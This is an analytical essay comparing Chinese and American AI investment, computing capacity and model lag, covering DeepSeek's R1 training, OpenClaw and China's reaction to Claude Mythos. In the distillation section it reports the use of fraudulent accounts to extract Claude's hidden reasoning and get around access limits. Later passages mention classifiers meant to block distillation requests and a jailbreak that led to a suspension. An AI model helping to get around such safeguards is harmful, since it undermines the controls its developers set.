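Alibaba's figures come from 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Tencent's come from KrASIA's *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter* (2025), GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026) and NextFin News, which also reports Baidu's. Malik (2025), in *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals*, cites the Financial Times for the ByteDance plan.

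Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent about 139 billion yuan (roughly $20 billion) in the spring quarter of 2026, more than the $12.4 billion that private investors put into Chinese AI start-ups in all of 2025. The widely quoted finding that Americans invest 23 times as much in AI as the Chinese therefore applies only to start-up funding. The gap in capital spending is smaller but still large. ByteDance plans to spend $22.7 billion in 2026, about a seventh of the average planned by the four biggest American spenders.

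Alibaba said in early 2025 that it would invest more than 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years, more than in the previous ten years combined. This does not necessarily mean that its spending would rise above the earlier trend, because a company whose spending grows by about 23 per cent every year will always spend as much in any three years as in the ten before them. On that path, Alibaba would have spent about 100 billion yuan in the first year of the plan and 125 billion in the second.

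Alibaba invested about 120 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025, according to EHangzhou's *Demand for AI services drives Q3 growth for Alibaba* (2025). It then spent 118 billion yuan in two quarters of 2026, though this figure covers all its capital spending. The first year was moderately above the assumed trend and the second was far above it. This is the best evidence here that a Chinese company has intensified its AI effort. Because real spending doesn't grow smoothly, how far it exceeded the trend is only a rough guess.

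Some of the increase in spending did not buy more computing power. Alibaba attributed its 60 per cent rise in the quarter to September 2026 partly to added computing capacity, but also to more expensive chip components and the timing of purchases (东方财富网, *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元*, 2026). Tencent's record quarter is even harder to interpret, because about 51 billion of the 59 billion yuan was advance payment for computing it had not yet received. Three quarters earlier, Tencent had cut its spending by 24 per cent and told investors that its 2025 total would fall short of its forecast.

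The timing makes ChatGPT an unlikely direct cause of Alibaba's spending in the twelve months to September 2025. That period began almost two years after ChatGPT's release, and by then Alibaba had many other reasons to spend, including DeepSeek's success and its own paying customers. ChatGPT may plausibly have contributed indirectly, by creating demand that took about two years to become large and that Alibaba then built data centres to meet. Alibaba's revenue from AI products has at least doubled from a year earlier in every quarter since the summer of 2023, when Chinese chatbots were coming onto the market. The $5 billion of Nvidia orders in 2023 suggests that some companies started investing sooner.

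Alibaba's plans also changed quickly. In May 2026 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it would probably spend "far, far" more than its earlier target, Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026) reported. In November, Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for computing and total investment because governments around the world were changing their rules on computing power. By then chip controls were limiting what the company could usefully spend, so a cut in spending in 2027 would not necessarily mean that Alibaba had lost interest in matching American models.

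### Counts of services and models

The number of generative AI services that companies registered with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. This near-quadrupling is probably a very misleading sign of a surge. Robin Li's count of 238 models matches the 2024 figure only by coincidence.

The CAC began registering these services only in August 2023, when its rules took effect. The register doesn't show how many companies were working on such services before then, so it can't show whether growth rose beyond an earlier trend. The monthly rate of registration rose by only about 40 per cent between the two years. Using monthly rates adjusts for the short first year, but there is still no earlier rate to compare them with.

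A rise in registrations does not necessarily mean more effort, either. The number also goes up when officials clear a backlog, when they begin to enforce the rule on companies that had ignored it, or when a bank and a travel agency each register a chatbot that runs on the same Alibaba model. A rise of this last kind is good evidence that AI is spreading through the economy, which is the aim of AI Plus, but it is little help in judging whether anyone is spending more to catch up with OpenAI.

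Epoch AI's list of notable models is a better measure of serious work, because a model has to stand out in some way to be included. The rush of 2023 produced well over a hundred Chinese models, but Stanford HAI's 2024 report counted 15 notable ones from China for that year, and its 2025 report counted 15 again for 2024. The number doubled to 30 in 2025, against 50 American ones, according to Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*.

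The doubling fits a delayed response to ChatGPT, since a new company needs time to hire people, buy chips and learn to train good models. It fits a response to R1 at least as well. Part of the doubling may also come from observers looking more carefully at Chinese models after DeepSeek surprised them.

### Computing power

Rapid growth is normal in AI computing, so growth alone does not show a departure from trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the computing used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. A Chinese laboratory that tripled its training computing every year would still fall behind that trend.

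*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China's official total for AI computing was 788 exaflops in June 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, and the total equals about 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their rated speed. The market research company IDC expected China to have 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025 and 2,782 by 2028, or growth of about 39 per cent a year. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, and so more than tripling every year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026). If both growth rates are right, China's capacity is growing but its share of the world total is shrinking. Tao cites an Epoch AI estimate that China has about 15 per cent of the world total and the United States about 70 per cent.

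Official totals also count computing that hardly anyone uses. In April 2024 Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, a government research body, warned that many places were building data centres to suit equipment sellers' plans, without enough regard for demand. In The Star's *Tech war* (2024), an employee of a Chinese chip start-up similarly described provincial governments that wanted to help the local economy and gave little thought to how the centres would operate. Many of the centres were too small or too far from the big cities to attract customers. This spending would count as intensification if it exceeded the earlier trend, but empty data centres do little to help China catch up with American models.

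### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei put a lot of effort into its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, for a modest result. The centre is one of the largest in China and runs on Huawei's own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reconstructs its history from satellite pictures, company statements and the size of its cooling equipment.

| Date | What happened | Computing power, in H100s |
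|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Builders begin to clear the land after an official ceremony | 0 |
| June 2025 | First building opens | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second building opens | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building opens | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | Fourth building expected to open | 104,000 |
| February 2028 | Fifth building expected to open | 141,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has cost $6.4 billion so far and expects the total to reach $13.3 billion by early 2028. Huawei more than quadrupled the site's capacity in fourteen months. Yet Horinger has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). That implies Colossus 2 has the capacity of roughly 1.2 million H100s, more than the official total for all of China in mid-2025.

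The ratio of Horinger's computing power to that of the largest American site has barely changed since Horinger opened. In late June 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, the largest American site had the computing power of 300,000 H100s, and Horinger had about 6 per cent of that. Huawei kept pace with American growth from a very low starting point, so the steep rise in Horinger's capacity counts as a surge in absolute terms but not relative to the American leaders.

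More money would not have closed the gap quickly, because Huawei can't buy enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. It also expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times over the same period.

However, Horinger is a single site, so its figures can't represent all of China. Epoch AI's survey of data centres covers about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing, so it could have missed a larger Chinese site. Horinger's figures also exclude the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use to train models, some of which they rent in other countries.

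### The gap between the best models

Chinese models have done much better than one would expect from the chip figures. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had lagged behind the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. The Next Web (2026) reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by less than three percentage points in the AI Index in spring 2026, and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since February 2025. Both estimates predate Claude Mythos, so the gap may have widened since.

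Horinger reached 81,000 H100s in August 2026, about the size of the largest site in August 2024, a Google site at Papillion, Nebraska. By this measure China is two years behind in computing power, more than three times its lag in models.

Several things could explain the difference. Chinese developers can learn from published American research and train their models on the outputs of American ones. They may also have become more efficient, as DeepSeek did. And no company uses every chip at its largest site to train one model, so the size of the site exaggerates the advantage in training. A good Chinese model is therefore weak evidence of greater effort.

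The performance figures also don't show whether ChatGPT helped China to catch up. Epoch AI's average lag covers only 2023 onward, so it can't be compared with an earlier one. In February 2023, industry experts in China put the gap at about two years. If they were right, Chinese developers caught up very quickly over the next two years. But the experts were giving their impressions just after the shock of ChatGPT's release, and they may have overestimated the gap.

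## How quickly Chinese companies answered later American releases

The lag between the best American and Chinese models has averaged seven months, but it has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Every model at the top of Epoch's capability index in that period has been American. A short gap may mean that a Chinese company reacted quickly to an American model, or that it was already building something similar. The date its work began therefore matters as much as the release date.

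For each American release, the table lists the first Chinese models or products that did roughly the same job about as well. Some entries rely on the developer's own claims because good outside tests are lacking.

| Foreign release | Date shown | Chinese counterpart | Lag | When the Chinese work began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Baidu's Ernie 4.0, October 2023, by Baidu's account; probably about May 2024 on Epoch AI's index | 7 or 14 months | Baidu's earlier, most start-ups' after ChatGPT |
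| Sora, video generator | 15 February 2024 | Vidu, 27 April 2024; Kling, 6 June 2024 | 10 or 16 weeks | Vidu's design dates from 2022; Kling's start is unclear |
| o1-preview, reasoning model | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024; R1, 20 January 2025 | About 2 or 4 months | Algorithm before o1, main training probably after |
| Operator, web agent | 23 January 2025 | Manus, 6 March 2025 | 6 weeks | Probably before Operator |
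| Claude Sonnet 4.5, coding and agent model | 29 September 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 November 2025 | 5 weeks | Before; it extends a model from July |
| OpenClaw, Austrian open-source agent | November 2025 | Versions from Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, March 2026 | 4 months | After |

### GPT-4 and Sora

Baidu's first Ernie Bot was much weaker than GPT-4, but in October 2023 Robin Li said that Ernie 4.0 was in no way inferior to OpenAI's model. Epoch AI's figures suggest that a Chinese model first matched GPT-4 later, around May 2024. The longest gap it reports is 14 months, which most likely refers to GPT-4.

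Many Chinese companies had begun responding within weeks of ChatGPT's release, but GPT-4 took so much computation to train that matching it could take a long time even after a quick start. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about five times what DeepSeek needed for R1 almost two years later.

Chinese counterparts to Sora appeared much faster. In February 2024 OpenAI showed videos of up to a minute that Sora had made from written descriptions. Ten weeks later the Beijing start-up Shengshu and Tsinghua University presented Vidu, which made clips of up to 16 seconds. But Shengshu's researchers had already published the basic design in September 2022, three months before American researchers published the design behind Sora. Both designs put a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, into an image generator. Shengshu's chief scientist, Zhu Jun, said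 that Sora had turned out to follow the same technical route and that this made the team more determined to continue. Sora's release may also have sped up their work.

Kuaishou, a short-video company, began letting people in China use its video generator Kling in June, six months before OpenAI opened Sora to the public in December. Kuaishou had seen Sora's sample videos and OpenAI's outline of the design, but it could not have trained Kling on many of Sora's outputs, because OpenAI had let only a few testers and artists use Sora. Kling shows that a company can quickly produce a good counterpart after seeing little more than a demonstration.

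### What o1 revealed and what OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It placed among the top 500 American students on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that rewards good results. Scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning.

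OpenAI published a few complete examples of o1's reasoning but hid the rest from users. It gave several reasons, including "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train on the reasoning.

Competitors could still learn from o1 that the result was possible, that reinforcement learning was the main method, and what useful reasoning looked like. They had no way to tell which problems OpenAI had used in training, whether it had rewarded each step or only the final answer, or how good a model had to be before the training would work. They also did not know whether o1 searched through many branching solutions, as AlphaGo had searched through possible moves.

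Chinese companies and universities tried anyway. Moonshot soon updated its chatbot to "think and reflect", Jiang reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot*. In Moonshot's own tests, its next reasoning model, K0-math, reached 83 per cent of the AIME score of o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, according to KrASIA.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) wrote in *O1 Replication Journey* that o1 had "catalyzed a race" to replicate it. Their team, mostly in Shanghai, first guessed that this required a search through branching solutions. They then tried the simpler method of collecting tens of thousands of long solutions from o1 and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math on them. The resulting model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. It beat o1-preview by only one problem, though the paper's subtitle uses the word "surpassing". Even so, a university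 team came close to o1-preview on mathematics in ten weeks without learning how OpenAI had trained it.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned only to continue text, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote several solutions to each problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.

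The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each solution with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model wrote four solutions and only one was correct. The average reward would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct solution would have an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes the model more likely to write solutions like the correct one and less likely to write solutions like the others, with limits on how far the model may change at once. If all four were wrong, they would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. The method therefore works only if the model already solves some of the problems occasionally.

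DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it how to reason. During training, its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and it handled everyday requests poorly. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval, a test of everyday requests (%) |
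|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Used trial and error on problems with checkable answers | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1 | Trained the base model on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, after people and another model had made them readable | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Repeated the trial and error, with an extra reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | Trained on about 600,000 correct solutions from the stage 2 model and 200,000 examples of other tasks | 78.1 | 62.1 |
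| R1, stage 4 | Used trial and error on both kinds of task, with other models judging the everyday answers | 79.8 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek deliberately waited to use models as judges in R1's training because such judges can be fooled. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek could add them safely only after the earlier stages had made R1's reasoning solid.

DeepSeek's finished model scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek spent only $294,000 on the reasoning training, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), released with the model, described the main stages of training, so outsiders learned far more about training a reasoning model from DeepSeek than from OpenAI.

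### Whether work on R1 began before o1

DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so its main tool was not a response to OpenAI's model. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that the company also released R1-Lite-Preview, which used a smaller base model than R1, in November. That was about two months after o1, which would have been very little time to start from nothing.

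According to the paper's supplement, DeepSeek first tried this training on two small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and got no meaningful improvement on the AIME. It succeeded only after moving to larger models, including a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. That was apparently Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released a week after o1, so at least some of the successes came after o1, though the failures could have come before it.

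The supplement also mentions an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score to 22.3 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own tuned version. DeepSeek writes that it conducted the experiment "prior to the launch" of o1, but this may mean only that Alibaba had released the base model by then. At least part of the testing came later, because the results include the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release. The experiment is good evidence that the method works on a model that had not been trained on o1's reasoning, but weaker evidence of when DeepSeek began.

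DeepSeek also spent time on two approaches that failed: scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through branching solutions. Many people suspected that OpenAI had used one or both. These failed attempts suggest that DeepSeek did not know OpenAI's method.

Most likely, DeepSeek already had the algorithm and perhaps some disappointing experiments, and o1 gave it a reason to try again with much larger models. The extra training cost only $294,000, so DeepSeek redirected some of its chips and staff but may not have increased its total effort.

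### Agents and the OpenClaw rush

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use websites on a person's behalf. Six weeks later a start-up with Chinese founders answered with Manus, which could research a subject, write code and build web pages with little supervision. Manus relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude, so it did not show that a Chinese company had trained a model as good as Operator's.

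Moonshot trained its own model, Kimi K2, and released it in July 2025. ChinaTalk reported that many people compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a popular model for coding that Anthropic had last updated almost nine months earlier. In November Moonshot added reasoning and positioned the new version, Kimi K2 Thinking, directly against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as zhangxinyue (2025) wrote for the technology site TMTPost. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 146 but clearly below GPT-5's 150.

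Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking only five weeks after Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Sonnet 4.5 can't have prompted the project, because Moonshot was extending a model it had released in July. In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which could divide a job among several agents working at once (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*). Companies on both sides release models so often that a lag of a few weeks mostly reflects when each one finished its next version.

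Chinese companies responded differently to OpenClaw, free software that connects to a language model and then answers email, manages calendars or books hotels. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) dates the corporate rush to adopt it to the weeks after Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February. In March, Tencent put a version into WeChat and Alibaba launched a platform for business agents. Baidu and JD.com also introduced versions, and crowds came to company offices for help installing the software. Shenzhen, Wuxi and other cities offered subsidies of 2 million to 10 million yuan to developers of open-source projects.

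The burst of activity around OpenClaw is poor evidence of how Chinese companies respond to American advances. OpenClaw was not American when it came out, and anyone could copy its code. Cloud companies also had a commercial motive, because agents use a lot of paid computing. Within a month, many users had found OpenClaw too expensive or too difficult, and the authorities were warning about its security. Those warnings pushed people towards Chinese versions, which they thought were safer.

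### Distillation and Anthropic's accusations

Manus paid for an American model and built on it. A company can also use such a model to improve its own through distillation, which means training a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher".

DeepSeek found that a small model improved far more from training on solutions written by R1 than from the kind of reinforcement learning used to train R1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47 per cent on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same model scored 72.6 per cent when it was trained on R1's solutions instead.

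On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, or training their own models on its outputs. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, often through resellers, to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly sought skills in coding and in using software tools. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gets around a company's decision to hide its model's reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades as rewards in its own training.

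Anthropic attributed the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It described this evidence in its post but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the three companies, and it used the post to argue for stronger defences and continued chip controls. But the accusation is specific, and the companies had a clear motive, since distillation is one way to keep up with little computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

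How much the Chinese models gained is harder to determine. Huang and colleagues improved a model's mathematics with only tens of thousands of o1's solutions, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have helped with a particular skill. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times the number of examples in R1's third stage. But some exchanges may have produced grades, test questions or useless answers, so the totals can't prove Anthropic's claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, though it may be right.

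The accusations joined an older argument about where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins (Lichtenberg, 2026, in Fortune). In April a White House memorandum adopted much of Anthropic's complaint. A Chinese reply, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), followed in May. It says that distillation is common everywhere, and that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley openly trained models on ChatGPT's outputs. It accuses Americans of a double standard because the American coding company Cursor built a product on Kimi K2.5 without mentioning it at first. It also points out that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

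The charge of hypocrisy has some merit, but the comparison with Cursor is weak because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to build on, whereas Anthropic had forbidden the use it complained of. The reply also contains no denial that the fraudulent accounts existed.

Fudan's technical argument is better. Distillation can't transfer a model's internal design, and DeepSeek developed its own memory-saving design. A company could copy many of Claude's skills and still have done original research on running models cheaply.

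OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek of a similar shortcut with R1. DeepSeek told the Nature paper's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers from those models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on such examples, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without them. The supplement's experiment with Qwen2-Math also suggests this.

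### Learning from a model and hearing about it

News of an American model can lead a company to start a project and help it raise money. Access to the model gives the company answers to train on, even if the news didn't change its plans. When Sora was announced in early 2024, outsiders had little more than the news, yet Kuaishou had a good counterpart within four months. With o1, outsiders also had the model's final answers, but not most of its reasoning. MiniMax had fuller access to Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

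That is the fastest Chinese reaction in any of these cases, but it shows only that MiniMax wanted the best available teacher model. The company was already training a new model, and Anthropic does not say that MiniMax spent more or hired anyone as a result.

If an American laboratory sells a model without publicity, competitors can still distil it. Announcing a model without letting anyone use it may make competitors feel more urgency, but it gives them nothing to copy. Distillation is better for catching up than for getting ahead because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a student model tends to remain less capable than its teacher.

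This may help explain why Chinese models have stayed close behind without taking the lead on Epoch AI's index. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put the lag at three to six months in May 2025. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, comparing Chinese open-weight models with closed ones, estimated a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven in 2026. The two organizations used different tests, so the institute's own comparison between years is the better evidence that the gap has narrowed. More distillation or better Chinese research could have narrowed it.

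### The objection from parallel research

Short lags may also have little to do with news or access, because researchers everywhere read the same papers and several groups often reach the next step at about the same time. Vidu is a good example. R1 also drew on public work, including earlier American research on getting models to reason in steps and on rewarding them for correct answers.

Other companies moved just as fast. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, three months after o1, and nobody suggests that it had to copy OpenAI. Moonshot published k1.5, which scored 77.5 per cent on the AIME, in the same week that DeepSeek released R1. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot did not use branching searches or score each step of the model's reasoning. The two companies could easily have arrived at such similar methods from the same published research.

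Several Chinese reasoning models appeared in the four months after o1, and their developers compared them with it. Parallel research doesn't explain this timing very well, because if Chinese laboratories had been working independently and at the same pace, one of them should sometimes have come first. A shortage of chips could keep Chinese companies behind even if they ignored American releases, but it would not make several of them turn to reasoning in the same autumn.

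Release dates can also be misleading. DeepSeek previewed V4 one day after the White House memorandum on distillation, and Fudan's commentary calls this "strategic timing". DeepSeek may have chosen the date in response to the memorandum, but it must have started work on the model much earlier.

The resources needed to catch up explain much of the difference in response times. Matching GPT-4 took an enormous amount of computing, and Chinese companies probably needed 14 months to do it, even though many had started at once. DeepSeek matched o1 in four months, using a good base model, a published algorithm and a few hundred thousand dollars of extra training. Chinese developers would probably have built reasoning models without o1, because Google or another company would soon have shown one. But DeepSeek's first small experiments had failed, and without o1 it would have had less reason to believe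 that larger ones would work.

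## Claude Mythos, a model China could see but not use

Chinese developers could train on the answers of o1 and Claude, not just read about them, so those cases can't fully separate the effect of seeing an American model from the effect of using it. The case of Claude Mythos comes closer to separating them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them with little human help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* recounts that engineers could set it a task and wake up to "a complete, working exploit". Anthropic published test scores and examples, but gave the model only to selected organisations, which would use it to repair their software. This programme, Project Glasswing, had more than 40 members, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, but no Chinese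 organisations.

Mythos is an imperfect test of whether news of American progress is enough to make China speed up. People in China learned that the model existed and that they couldn't use it at the same time, so some of their reaction was to the exclusion. They also had some access to Anthropic's other work. Many used older Claude models through resellers, and in late March Anthropic had accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its programming tool. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public. China was therefore limited to watching for only about two months, although the hacking abilities that caused the alarm stayed out of reach for longer.

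### Reactions in April

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translates several of the first responses from the Chinese technology press, found "slightly-grudging esteem" and few loud doubts about what the model could do, even though some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports chip controls and often warns about AI in the hands of dictatorships. A writer for GeekPark, a site about start-ups, defended the decision to withhold Mythos, arguing that publicity would encourage people to prepare while a general release could cause a catastrophe.

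Founder Park, GeekPark's sister publication for company founders, was gloomier. It suggested that Anthropic could make more money by charging for protection against Mythos than by selling access to it. It also argued that Chinese companies had been able to follow the leaders only because the leaders sold their best models to everybody. If the leaders stopped, weaker laboratories could not distil those models and would struggle even to learn how they solved problems, so China would fall further behind.

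Security experts worried more about attacks. An anonymous researcher told the consumer technology outlet X.PIN that if everything in Anthropic's technical report was true, half of the people in internet security "should just jump into a river". The researcher later called this hyperbole and pointed out that none of the published flaws would let anyone empty an Alipay account. The main change was that a serious attack might no longer need an expert, so the researcher thought it sensible to let large companies check their systems first.

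China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC objected that all those companies were foreign. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same open-source software as American ones, and Mythos had found serious flaws in it. Glasswing members could learn about the flaws and fix them early, while Chinese companies would have to find them on their own. IDC expected the gap in security technology to widen.

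IDC's argument is good but somewhat overstated, because Glasswing members normally publish their fixes to open-source programs, and anyone in China can install them. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that update slowly become easier to attack. The argument applies best to the period before a fix is published, and to software that only Chinese organisations use, which Glasswing members had no reason to check.

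### The request in Singapore and the June suspension

The New York Times reported that a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos at a closed meeting in Singapore, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. Anthropic refused. The Carnegie Endowment had organised the meeting as a Track 2 dialogue, in which people without official authority discuss matters that their governments may take up later. The request alarmed staff at the White House National Security Council, and American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

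The officials were inferring this, and they didn't say publicly what they based it on. A think-tank researcher could well have asked without instructions. If the officials were right, though, the Chinese government took Mythos seriously within weeks and first tried asking, the easiest response available.

Fable 5, released on 9 June, gave the public much of Mythos's skill in programming and science but blocked the uses that interested Chinese laboratories most. Shen explained in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (2026) that separate programs called classifiers checked each request. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the development of advanced language models, including distillation, Fable 5 passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable 5 to speed up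 their work. Anthropic withdrew part of its enforcement plan after researchers around the world complained.

A few days later the White House had Anthropic suspend its newest models outside the United States. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) traces the decision to Amazon, which had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same jailbreak, but that it was unclear what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

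The suspension formally changed little for China, since Anthropic had never sold Claude there, but it put European and Japanese customers in much the same position as Chinese ones. That made it harder to complain that Americans had singled China out, though it also supported the Chinese argument that nobody outside the United States should depend on an American model.

### Li Yan, Bloomberg's sources and Chen Yixin

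Li Yan, an official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, made that argument in June. Li's *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) describes Glasswing as an "exclusive AI club" and says Mythos made it even more urgent for China to have technology under its own control, which its leaders have long demanded. Li also wrote that Mythos provided "additional validation" of proposals for international AI governance that China had published in October 2023. This is a nearly pure case of confirmation, because Li used a new American model to support two policies China already had.

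Officials were more worried in private, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* summarised in August. Bloomberg's sources said officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented that Anthropic denied it to China even for ordinary use. The officials were also drafting possible retaliation in case Washington acted first, such as sanctions or putting American AI companies on a restricted list. Because Anthropic has no business in China, such penalties would have had little effect on it. The sources were anonymous, and with a summit a month away, Chinese officials may have wanted Washington to know they were upset. But the anxiety is plausible, and a senior official soon expressed some of it in public.

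On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed article on the risks of AI in the CAC's journal. Stan's *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (2026) reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, in Chinese and in English. He wrote that they marked a point at which AI was making it much more efficient to find flaws and develop malicious software, which brought serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also did not mention China's own hacking.

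Chen's article is the best evidence that a particular American model had worried someone near the top of the Chinese state. By comparison, the Politburo's 2023 sentence on general AI named no foreign product. Even so, Chen ranked hacking second among six risks, after the political threat to the Party. He also criticised export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good". In the quoted passages, he describes a threat that China should guard against but does not call for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos.

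### What China did

The main Chinese steps after April fall roughly into three groups: building stronger models faster (acceleration), protecting Chinese systems (defence), and limiting what AI does or who can use it (caution). Many of these steps had other causes, so the last column matters most.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind | Who connects it with Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | A security company, NSFOCUS, publishes a plan against AI attacks | Defence | The company |
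| By June | DeepSeek raises $7.4 billion | Acceleration | Three unnamed people who know its founder's thinking |
| June | A founder of Z.ai forecasts a model equal to Mythos by the end of the year | Acceleration, if it happens | The founder |
| 24 June | Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 calls for a Chinese Mythos | Acceleration, if anyone acts on it | Zhou |
| 29 June | The State Council calls for very large computing clusters | Acceleration | Nobody, in the official account |
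| July | Regulators consider limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models | Caution or defence | Outside observers |
| July | The government warns about old versions of Claude Code | Defence | Nobody |
| July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | Acceleration | Outside observers |
| 17 July | Xi says AI must remain under human control | Caution | Outside observers |
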